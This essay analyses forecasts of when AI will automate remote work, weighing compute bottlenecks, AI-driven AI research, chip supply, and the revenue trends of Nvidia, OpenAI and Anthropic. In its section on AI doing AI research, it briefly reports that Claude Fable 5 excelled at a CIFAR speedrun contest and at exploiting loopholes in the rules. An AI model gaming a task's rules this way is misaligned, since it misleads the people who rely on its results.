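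Another objection is that an elasticity as low as 0.7 doesn't fit how AI labs buy chips. Since 2012 the computing power available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the research workforce by three or four at most. If the elasticity were that low, chips should have become so abundant relative to people that an extra chip would be nearly worthless, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on them. Instead, labs buy as many as they can get. Davidson found this objection convincing against the simple formula, but less so against a version that counts large experiments instead of raw computing power.

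Davidson expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. According to the table above, a bottleneck that weak would still allow progress to become ten or more times faster. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software efficiency will improve by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more chips. If it now triples each year, that would require about ten times the current pace. Erdil's one-in-ten chance is also for a tenfold acceleration, but one that occurs within a fixed decade and lasts only a few months. Davidson wasn't sure that he and Erdil disagreed much.

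Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more confident in the loop and thinks there is roughly a 50 percent chance that a software-only singularity is feasible. The central question for him is whether a lab whose employees all worked twice as fast would improve its software more than twice as fast. This would be difficult because the employees would have no more chips than before.

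### What labs' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI labs directly, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between people and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. Labs should therefore have used far more computing power per employee if chips can easily replace people, but barely more if research needs both in fixed proportions.

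They tested two versions of this idea. The first treats all research compute alike. The second counts how many experiments a lab could run on models close in size to its largest, so each experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow.

| Data and method | Elasticity, raw research compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
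| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A true elasticity can't be negative, but most of the figures in the last column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments. The figures in the first column mostly support Davidson and Greenblatt, while those in the last column support Erdil more strongly than his own figure of 0.7 does.

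The elasticity of 0.89 is an exception in the first column because it is below 1, where Whitfill and Wu's model no longer produces a singularity under plausible conditions. In practice, this might not matter for a long time, because with equal weights the ceiling would be around 300 times the current pace.

Whitfill and Wu are cautious about choosing between the columns. They have better data for the first, but one reason to lean towards the second is that allowing for the size of the largest models completely changes the result, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure.

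The data are too poor to support more than a tentative conclusion. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, so their research compute figures are just their training compute figures divided by three. The second method uses both sets of figures, which helps explain why it fits the data so closely. The fixed ratio also means that the number of large experiments never changes in their data, although Davidson's argument depends on that number having fallen.

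The ratio itself is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models and 90 percent went to experiments. Part of the difference comes from definitions, but it still shows how little outsiders know about the most important input in this debate. A lab could learn more by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then comparing their progress.

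### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used more recent data to ask whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and multiplied three quantities: how much research improves software, how much better software improves models, and how much better models increase research. The first two are about 1 and 6.5. The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

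Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each additional point in a model's score had raised researchers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when coding tools brought little clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's researchers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the researchers probably overestimated their gain. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same period to reach the threshold.

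This result supports Erdil's view, but changing one assumption could reverse it. The calculation assumes that software efficiency triples each year. If it improves tenfold each year, as Ho believes, and research inputs grow no faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which the loop has already passed. Newer models probably also add more per point than older ones did, so an average over 16 points may understate the loop's current strength.

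Even a loop that passes the threshold could leave most of the economy largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program run faster, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. AI could improve ever faster at narrow tasks while its broad abilities lagged for lack of data. The acceleration could also be brief. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. In either case, AI research would accelerate, contrary to Erdil's expectation, while office work changed at roughly the pace he predicts.

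Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found nearly even odds with a different model. In this model, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks and do them with less and less computing power, and both must happen fast enough. Both are necessary because a vast number of mediocre AI researchers can't replace one outstanding scientist, and a brilliant AI is little help if the chips can run only a few copies.

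Using METR's time horizons, he estimated that the returns to research were 3.45 for the share of tasks, well above 1. For efficiency, he estimated 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sped up without limit in 49 percent of his simulations. That figure ranged from 0 percent when he assumed the slowest efficiency gains to 85 percent when he assumed the fastest.

Tadepalli's 49 percent odds would probably be lower if his model included experiments. It counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips on which they test their ideas, and Erdil thinks the bottleneck is in the testing. Tadepalli's estimate is therefore close to what Erdil and Barnett already accepted for a world where only research effort matters. Better data on efficiency would answer much of Tadepalli's question, but it wouldn't show how much the need for experiments limits progress.

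### AI systems doing AI research

By 2026 the loop had started, with AI doing much of the work of building AI. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes coding as a major component of AI research that AI can now automate. The people Clark meets at leading labs increasingly use AI to test and check code as well as write it.

AI has also begun to decide what to try. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Clark compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of its models at points in real research projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. This counts against Besiroglu's view that models are poor at seeing which directions are worth pursuing, though choosing the next step is easier than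 setting the direction of a whole project.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. The article also describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague instruction. In June, however, Anthropic said that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

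These reports support the short-timelines side on how soon AI can contribute to research, but they are weaker evidence on whether progress is speeding up. Both companies have an interest in showing that their products are useful. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so some of the extra output came from using more chips, the input Erdil expects to run short.

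Independent tests of how well AI does research by itself have had mixed results. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people rated AI's ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones. Carrying a project through seems to be harder. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra describe weaknesses in four attempts at autonomous research, both in AI's sense of what is worth trying and in how it carried out the work.

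AI agents also did badly in a July 2026 experiment. Researchers gave them the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the original authors judge the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different model and different supporting software, the agents failed in similar ways.

These failures support the claim that a research job involves far more than coding. They also fit the idea that AI improves first at work with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, yet often fail at complicated debugging. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program as quickly as possible on one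 chip. Claude Fable 5 excelled both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

We can't tell from a handful of failed attempts how long the weakness will last. Human teams also try many ideas before finding one that works, and a lab could let its AI researchers try far more. But if each good idea takes a great many experiments to find, the supply of chips again limits progress.

Recent rapid progress doesn't show what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

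## How much computing power it takes to replace remote workers

Even if AI could do every remote job, companies would need enough chips to run it in place of hundreds of millions of people. Erdil expects this to take far more computing power than the world had in 2025.

### A shrinking advantage

Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil estimates that they are only about 1,000 times faster at translation. They are less than ten times faster at work that requires more agency, such as the web research that OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. At that ratio, a report that takes the tool 20 minutes would take a person at most about three hours. People often assume that once AI can do a task at all, it will soon do it far faster and more cheaply than a person, and Erdil thinks they are generalizing from tasks that suit computers unusually well.

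Moravec's paradox would explain this pattern, because AI should have its largest advantage at tasks that evolution did little to prepare the brain for. Another, more practical reason is that reasoning models and agents generate more text on harder tasks, which takes more computing power. Erdil expects AI to become slower and more expensive as people give it longer and more varied work.

Three rough figures are weak evidence of a trend, and an agent's speed is not a reliable measure of what it costs to run. A company can make a model answer faster by paying for more chips, and a slow agent may still be cheap. Newer models are also not always slower. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of computer use in about half the time.

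### From remote workers to all human brains

Erdil starts from the premise that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as a human brain, or 10^15 FLOP/s, for each person it replaces, partly because it still needs more examples than a person does to learn something.

He then works out what the world could afford in 20 years. If chips keep getting cheaper at their past rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Spending $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10^33 FLOP, or about 10^26 FLOP/s over the 31.5 million seconds in a year. That is more than ten times the computing power of eight billion human brains, which comes to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

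The calculation starts with the brains of remote workers but ends with everyone's, including children's and farmers'. Erdil calls the end point a good default for when AI's work will become more economically important than human work, which is a different milestone from fully automating remote work.

If 500 million people, or about one worker in seven, have jobs that need only a computer, matching their brains would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP/s, a sixteenth of the total for humanity. Because people work only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week and chips can run all the time, the requirement falls to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or about 1/800 of the capacity Erdil calculated for 2045.

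### When the world will have enough chips

Computing capacity has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of them were running. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips sold have a combined capacity of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That period includes 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT. By October, Epoch AI had found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The dates below are simple extrapolations of those two rates from the end of 2025, not Epoch AI's forecasts.

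| Computing power needed | FLOP/s | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million remote workers, working hours only | 1.2 × 10^23 | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| 500 million remote workers, all hours | 5 × 10^23 | late 2028 | mid-2029 |
| All human brains | 8 × 10^24 | early 2031 | mid-2032 |
| Erdil's figure for 2045 | 10^26 | early 2033 | early 2035 |

Even the older, slower trend in Nvidia's chips, which Epoch AI puts at 2.3-fold growth a year since 2019, would reach 10^26 FLOP/s in about 2037.

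Recent data fit the faster column at least as well as the slower one. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that about 60 sites had a capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents in July, or 27 percent of the AI computing power in use worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million, compared with about 36 million on the seven-month trend. The true total may be lower, because some of the 60 sites were still under construction.

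Growth in raw operations per second may also understate growth in chips' capacity to run agents. An agent's speed depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and both have been improving. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Every date would be at least two years later if matching a brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s, the top of the usual range. Much of the world's computing capacity is also used for other work, such as training models or choosing what people see on Instagram. If only a quarter of it ran AI workers, the dates would slip by another 14 to 18 months. The dates in the first two rows would still fall well before 2045.

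### Money, electricity and chip factories

The growth in the table can't continue for long unless the economy grows much faster. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. By its estimate, performance per dollar of the chips companies bought rose about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. Even if that improvement continued, doubling capacity every seven months would require spending to rise about 2.2-fold a year, passing $10 trillion in 2029. Running 10^26 FLOP/s by 2033 would cost roughly $80 trillion a year, most of what the world now produces.

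This helps explain why Erdil's date is so much later. He caps spending at $10 trillion, after which capacity can grow only as chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computation each year, which is about the long-run average, $10 trillion will buy enough to match all human brains in about 2035 and enough for 10^26 FLOP/s in 2045. At 49 percent a year, the dates are about 2032 and 2038. The higher rate may not last, because performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

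Companies are already investing nearly as much as they can fund from their own operations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. To keep increasing investment, they would have to borrow more or earn much more from AI.

Electricity is another constraint. Chips equal to 15 million H100s draw over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. With equally efficient chips, matching every human brain would take over 10,000 gigawatts, about three times the world's average electricity output. Matching 500 million remote workers during working hours would take about 160 gigawatts.

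The smaller figure is within reach. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expect about 50 gigawatts to open in 2027. They quote an investor who thinks the industry will open only about half of that.

They also warn that the shortage could move from data centres to chips. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more. The machines that print the chips are especially hard to build, and Wiblin says the number in operation is growing only 20 percent a year.

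These limits make 10^26 FLOP/s unlikely by the early 2030s unless AI has already accelerated the economy, which Erdil expects to happen only after broad automation. They are much less of an obstacle to replacing remote workers, which may take less than a hundredth as much computing power. If AI needs only as much computing power as the people it replaces, the world will probably have enough for remote work by about 2030. So a date of 2045 depends on AI still lacking the necessary abilities or needing much more computing power than a brain.

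### What a chip earns

Erdil's second argument was based on AI revenue. In April 2025, he estimated that the industry took in low tens of billions of dollars a year and ran on a few million H100 equivalents. That is about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, close to world output per person. By his account, this revenue per unit had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though models had improved enormously. He saw no reason to expect it to rise dramatically before AI had automated the economy, and said he would not be surprised if it fell by 2030.

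Later data lead to different answers for the leading companies and for the industry. The figures for the end of 2026 are projections that assume OpenAI and Anthropic each quadruple their computing power during the year, as Epoch AI thought likely. Anthropic's chip count for May is also approximate, based on reports that its spending on computing power was doubling that spring.

| Chips counted | Revenue per year | H100 equivalents | Revenue for each |
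|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry, early 2025 (Erdil) | low tens of billions | low millions | about $10,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1 million or more | up to $9,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $47 billion | about 2 million | about $23,000 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | over $200 billion | about 11 million | about $18,000 |
| All chips in the world, same revenue | over $200 billion | 50 to 66 million | $3,000 to $4,000 |

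Anthropic's revenue per chip more than doubled in five months, which is hard to reconcile with Erdil's expectation. The last row leaves out every other AI company's revenue, so the apparent drop doesn't establish the fall he thought possible. His starting figure of $10,000 was probably also too high. Epoch AI's later estimates imply that companies had sold nearly 7 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2024, which would lower it to perhaps $3,000 to $4,500. Measured from that lower figure, revenue per chip across the industry has stayed roughly flat.

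Critics of the essay doubted that revenue per chip indicates much about how productive AI is. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2025, or $17,500 a year if it ran constantly. Competition tends to keep AI companies' prices close to the cost of their chips, even if customers would pay much more. Revenue per chip can therefore stay flat while AI becomes far more useful. It would reflect AI's full value only if chips became so scarce that customers had to bid against each other.

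### Chips that get more expensive with age

Something like that began to happen in 2026. Old chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones replace them. But Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026. The July price was slightly higher than two years earlier, although the world's computing power was tripling every year.

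Chip rents probably rose because AI agents suddenly became popular. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI-generated text seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Higher rents mean customers get more value from the same chip than they did a year earlier, because it runs better models. This counts against Erdil's view that revenue per chip would stay flat until AI had automated most of the economy.

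The shortage also supports him in one respect. He wrote in 2025 that supply arguably limited the use of agents more than demand did, and this became much clearer in 2026. If agents that can do only parts of a job already cause a shortage, agents that could do the whole job would push prices up much further. Employers would then use them first where labour is most expensive, and many lower-paid workers would keep their jobs for longer.

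### The cost of AI compared with a person

How far AI prices could rise before people became cheaper depends on what AI costs now. Wiblin cites *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research. Woodruff estimates that AI costs about 3 percent as much as human labour on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, and finds that this ratio has not risen as models have taken on longer tasks.

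That is direct evidence against Erdil's claim that the cost advantage shrinks as AI takes on harder work. A ten-hour task costs more than a ten-minute one whether a model or an employee does it. If an engineer earns $100 an hour, a ten-hour task costs $1,000 in wages, while using AI costs about $30. Even if the shortage made AI ten times as expensive, it would cost less than a third as much as the engineer.

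The price of AI is also higher than the cost of running it. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the year to May 2026, so running the models costs less than 30 percent of what its customers pay.

But METR's tasks are among those AI does best, and Erdil's prediction is mainly about messier work, which models often fail to complete at any price. Checking the results can also cost more than producing them. If the engineer spends an hour reviewing the AI's ten-hour task, that hour costs $100, more than three times what the AI cost. The 3 percent figure makes it unlikely that expensive chips will delay the automation of programming, but it is much weaker evidence about a job like managing a café.

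### Workers who are faster or smarter than people

Critics of Erdil's calculation also object that it treats an AI worker as roughly equal to a human one. They argue that technology would surely advance much more slowly if everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and nobody were cleverer than today's average person. By the same reasoning, AI that was much faster and smarter than people should speed up progress.

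Companies can already pay extra to run models faster. If speed is valuable, they would use fast AI in a few important fields, such as chip design, long before they had enough chips to replace every accountant. By the time AI took over the rest of remote work, it might be far better than any person, and the number of human brains it replaced would no longer indicate how many chips the work required.

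Erdil accepts that AI workers have advantages. A company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas every human accountant has to learn the job separately. Companies can also use scarce computing power to replace their most productive workers first. He expects these advantages to make AI more productive than people per FLOP in the long run, perhaps after AI has automated most of the economy. He doubts they will do so in the short run, because AI already had them when he wrote and they had not made its revenue per chip unusually high.

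His doubts about speed are reasonable for work that involves a lot of waiting. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for customers, suppliers or test results, a worker who thinks 50 times faster finishes it only about twice as fast. Adding workers who think at normal speed may help as much for less money.

The argument from revenue is weaker. In 2025 AI could seldom finish a whole job by itself, so a person had to do the rest, and that person's pace limited how much AI's speed was worth. A model that drafts a contract in ten seconds saves little time if a lawyer then spends an hour correcting it. Once AI can do the whole job, that limit disappears, so AI's earlier revenue is a poor guide to what its speed will be worth.

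## From AI revenue to a date

Erdil's median of about 2045 comes from a projection of AI revenue. He estimated how much AI would earn if it did all the world's remote work, looked at how fast revenue was growing towards that amount, and allowed for growth to slow. The size of the slowdown is the least certain of these three inputs and has the largest effect on the date.

### Why revenue, and why Nvidia's

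The most common argument for short timelines is that AI has improved enormously in five years and doesn't seem to have far to go. Erdil objects that this extrapolates a trend without naming it. A forecaster needs a quantity to measure and the level at which AI could do every remote job. Benchmarks don't provide this, because nobody knows what score on which test would show that AI could do those jobs. Erdil suspects that people are extrapolating how impressive the models seem. Labour's share of the US economy is easier to measure and should fall as machines take over paid work, but extrapolating its trend gives a date a century or more away.

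Forecasters using AI revenue can at least set a target in the same unit, because economists can estimate what remote workers earn. Revenue also reflects what customers find worth paying for, which a test score may not.

Erdil thought Nvidia's revenue was probably the best series to use. The company is public, so it publishes results every quarter, and it sells chips to large technology companies and other buyers as well as to AI labs. But its revenue is what companies spend to offer AI, which can differ greatly from what customers pay to use it. Nvidia's revenue also leaves out spending on rival chips, such as the Amazon Trainium chips that Anthropic has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

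### The wages of remote workers

The calculation of the target starts from US output of about $27 trillion a year. Workers receive around 60 percent of that, or $16 trillion. The economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of American wages, or $7.4 trillion of that total. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because these jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

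The reduction is a reasonable guess. It implies that remote jobs account for about 26 percent of wages outside the United States, a little over half the American share.

### Three ways to extend the trend

At the start of 2025, Nvidia's annual revenue was roughly $150 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take about seven doublings. Erdil drew three curves, which differ in how quickly growth slows. A simplified version, in which the first doubling takes one year, shows how they work.

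If growth never slows, seven doublings take seven years. Erdil's own curve of this kind takes seven to eight.

If the growth rate halves with each doubling, the doublings take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 years, or 127 in all. Revenue that rises by the same amount every year roughly follows this pattern. Erdil's linear extrapolation takes even longer. He observed that Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that rate it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He considered this clearly too pessimistic, because he expects automation to speed up growth eventually.

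His preferred curve lies between these two, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent at each doubling. The doublings then take about 1, 1.4, 2, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, a total of 26. That would put full automation of remote work in 2051, six years later than his median. The length assumed for the first doubling could easily explain the difference, since a first doubling of nine months would shorten the total to less than 20 years.

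The end of this curve is harder to reconcile with the rest of Erdil's argument. The last two doublings take more than 14 of the 26 years, as AI revenue rises from about a quarter of the world's remote wages to nearly all of them. He expects broad automation to make the economy grow much faster, so growth in AI revenue should at some point stop slowing. If the growth rate held steady after revenue reached $4.8 trillion, the total would fall from 26 years to about 20.

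The 30 percent figure has no derivation behind it. Erdil acknowledged that it affects the date but wrote that "anything pricing in some slowdown" would still give a timeline of several decades. The simplified version doesn't bear this out:

| Fall in the growth rate at each doubling | Years to reach about $20 trillion | Date, counting from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2032 |
| 10 percent | 10 | late 2034 |
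| 20 percent | 15 | 2040 |
| 25 percent | 19 | 2044 |
| 30 percent | 26 | 2051 |
| 40 percent | 52 | 2077 |
| 50 percent | 127 | 2152 |

A mild slowdown in growth adds only a few years. The wait reaches two decades only if the growth rate falls by about a quarter or more each time, and larger declines quickly delay the date much further. Someone who accepted the rest of the argument could therefore defend either 2035 or 2077, depending on the slowdown they assumed.

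The target also matters more if growth slows. If growth never slows, halving the target to $10 trillion brings the date forward by one year. On the 30 percent curve, it brings the date forward by eight and a half years, the time the last doubling takes. There is a good case for a lower target, because Nvidia would receive only part of what customers paid for AI. The rest would go to electricity, buildings, staff, other chipmakers and the AI companies' own profits.

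### The dotcom precedent

Erdil uses the Internet as an example of fast growth that did not last. By his figures, the revenue of the world's Internet companies doubled every year on average between 1990 and 2000, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. If it had kept doubling, it would have passed $20 trillion by 2005. Instead, growth slowed about tenfold after the dotcom boom ended, and these companies still take in less than $10 trillion a year.

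After inflation, Erdil counts ten doublings in the 1990s and at most two since. His upper limit of $10 trillion would allow nearly three, because it is 12.5 times the figure for 2000 and prices have not quite doubled since then. Either way, growth has been much slower than in the 1990s. To reach the target, AI would have to earn more than twice as much as all Internet companies do now.

The Internet's history is evidence that AI revenue growth will slow, but weaker evidence that it will follow Erdil's middle curve, where growth eases from the first doubling onwards. Internet revenue grew roughly a thousandfold before its growth slowed abruptly, so a forecaster in 1998 who looked only at revenue would have had no warning of the slowdown. If AI revenue behaves the same way, several more years of doubling would give us little evidence about whether it will reach $20 trillion.

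Erdil thinks AI will eventually escape the limits that stopped the dotcom boom, because its output can pay for more AI. He expects this only after AI has automated a large part of the economy.

Another reason to expect slower growth before then is that Nvidia's revenue would reach $4.8 trillion a year by early 2030 if it kept doubling annually, about 4 percent of current world output.

### Nvidia's results since the forecast

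Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. That is a rate of $463 billion a year, about three times the rate at the start of 2025.

The simplified curves would have put the annual figure at about $500 billion with no slowdown, $430 billion if the growth rate fell by 30 percent at each doubling, and $390 billion if it halved. The actual result lies between the first two, which are still too close together to show which curve fits better. By early 2030 those two curves will be easy to tell apart, at $4.8 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

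The results do rule out Erdil's straight-line extrapolation, which would have reached only $290 billion by October 2026. Nvidia added nearly $80 billion to its annualised revenue in the latest quarter, four times the $20 billion a quarter that he had observed.

Erdil also cited falling growth rates in Nvidia's quarterly reports as a reason to expect a slowdown, but those rates have since risen. Revenue grew at an annual rate of roughly 64 percent between January and October 2025, then doubled over the following twelve months. In April 2025, he wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. Nvidia's revenue has so far doubled about 1.6 times in a year and three-quarters.

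Even this short period greatly changes the slower forecasts. Nvidia's revenue now has to double about 5.4 more times to reach $20 trillion. If the next doubling takes a year and the 30 percent slowdown starts after it, revenue reaches that level in late 2040 instead of 2051. This happens to match Erdil's median of 2040, which he held by November 2026. With no slowdown, the date is still 2032.

The signs for the next few months are mixed. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, up 12 percent, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the quarter includes an extra week. Over the usual thirteen weeks, the forecast comes to about $121 billion, only 4 percent more than in the latest quarter, when revenue grew 20 percent. However, the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors in China, and companies often forecast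 cautiously. Nvidia also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it is evidently not planning for flat demand.

### What AI companies earn from customers

When Erdil chose Nvidia, most information about the leading AI labs' revenue came from leaks. Anthropic has since gone public and had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from people familiar with them.

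| Company | Third quarter of 2025, annualised | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | Growth | Latest annualised figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $228 billion | $463 billion | twofold | not applicable |
| OpenAI | about $14 billion | $40 billion | almost threefold | about $50 billion, end of November |
| Anthropic | $5.5 billion | $68 billion | twelvefold | $81 billion, end of October |

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly five and a half times as much as a year earlier. All three simplified curves have revenue only doubling in the first year, so they would have been much too low.

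If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing at that rate, it would reach $20 trillion in late 2029, or in about 2038 if the growth rate fell by 30 percent each time revenue doubled. These dates are less reliable than those based on Nvidia, because the companies started from a very low base and young companies can grow quickly for a while by winning over early customers. But the dates show that Erdil's choice of Nvidia, though he had sensible reasons for it, made his forecast later.

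Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Its annualised revenue rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, then by only about half between May and the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the weaker third quarter partly to stronger competition and expected growth to pick up. It did in October, when revenue rose 14 percent. Anthropic nevertheless warns in its share prospectus that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

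OpenAI's fortunes changed even faster. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) described a company that had regained momentum. Just over three weeks later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, some 20 percent below what the company had expected. The report attributed this partly to customers' poor opinion of OpenAI's newest model. Those customers could turn to Anthropic, Google and others, so a flat period at OpenAI doesn't mean that spending on AI has stopped growing.

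The annualised figures in the table's last column are also imprecise. Ehsan explains that Anthropic takes its usage fees for the past 28 days, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees. One busy month can raise the figure considerably, and a quiet holiday season can lower it. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own figure.

### The revenue that would change Besiroglu's mind

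Besiroglu told Patel in April 2025 that, besides the video-game test, much higher earnings at OpenAI would make him reconsider. Patel suggested $100 billion, which he said would count as artificial general intelligence under one of OpenAI's contracts. Besiroglu replied that this would not greatly change his view, since he already gave it about a 40 percent chance, but that $500 billion would change it "quite a lot".

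Patel thought $100 billion in AI revenue should count for more. He argued that customers pay for a system that accomplishes their goals, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. AlphaZero, the board-game program, could never have earned that much. Erdil answered that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, but nobody concludes that removing oil's last limitations would soon transform the world economy.

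OpenAI's revenue is now halfway to $100 billion and a tenth of the way to $500 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have passed $100 billion. If OpenAI's revenue resumed tripling every year from December 2026, it would reach $100 billion in the second half of 2027 and $500 billion by early 2029.

Erdil's reply about oil is a problem for his own method. If an industry can earn trillions without transforming the economy, AI could earn $20 trillion without having automated all remote work. It might earn part of that from robots, entertainment or services that no employee provides today. He could answer that the $20 trillion equals the wages for a particular kind of work, so it is not arbitrary. That is a fair defence of the target, but only if AI earns the money by doing that work.

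Besiroglu's higher figure is a fortieth of Erdil's target. If OpenAI reached it, Besiroglu would presumably change his mind because of how fast it had done so, since AI revenue would still be far below the world's remote wages.

### Spending on chips and spending on AI

Nvidia's sales could collapse if they depend mainly on investors' hopes. Its customers buy chips now because they expect to earn money from them later. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's revenue was about twelve times that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the difference came from chips bought for other uses, such as choosing which advertisements people see, but much of it was a bet on future demand.

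EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made one such bet, signing purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing capacity. It expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in October. Extra capacity is already expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's third-quarter loss to computing power bought at short notice. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026.

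Some of the demand is also circular. Amazon and Alphabet have both invested in Anthropic, which spends part of the money on their cloud services. As Ehsan points out, this makes it hard to tell how much cloud service the two companies would sell without their investments.

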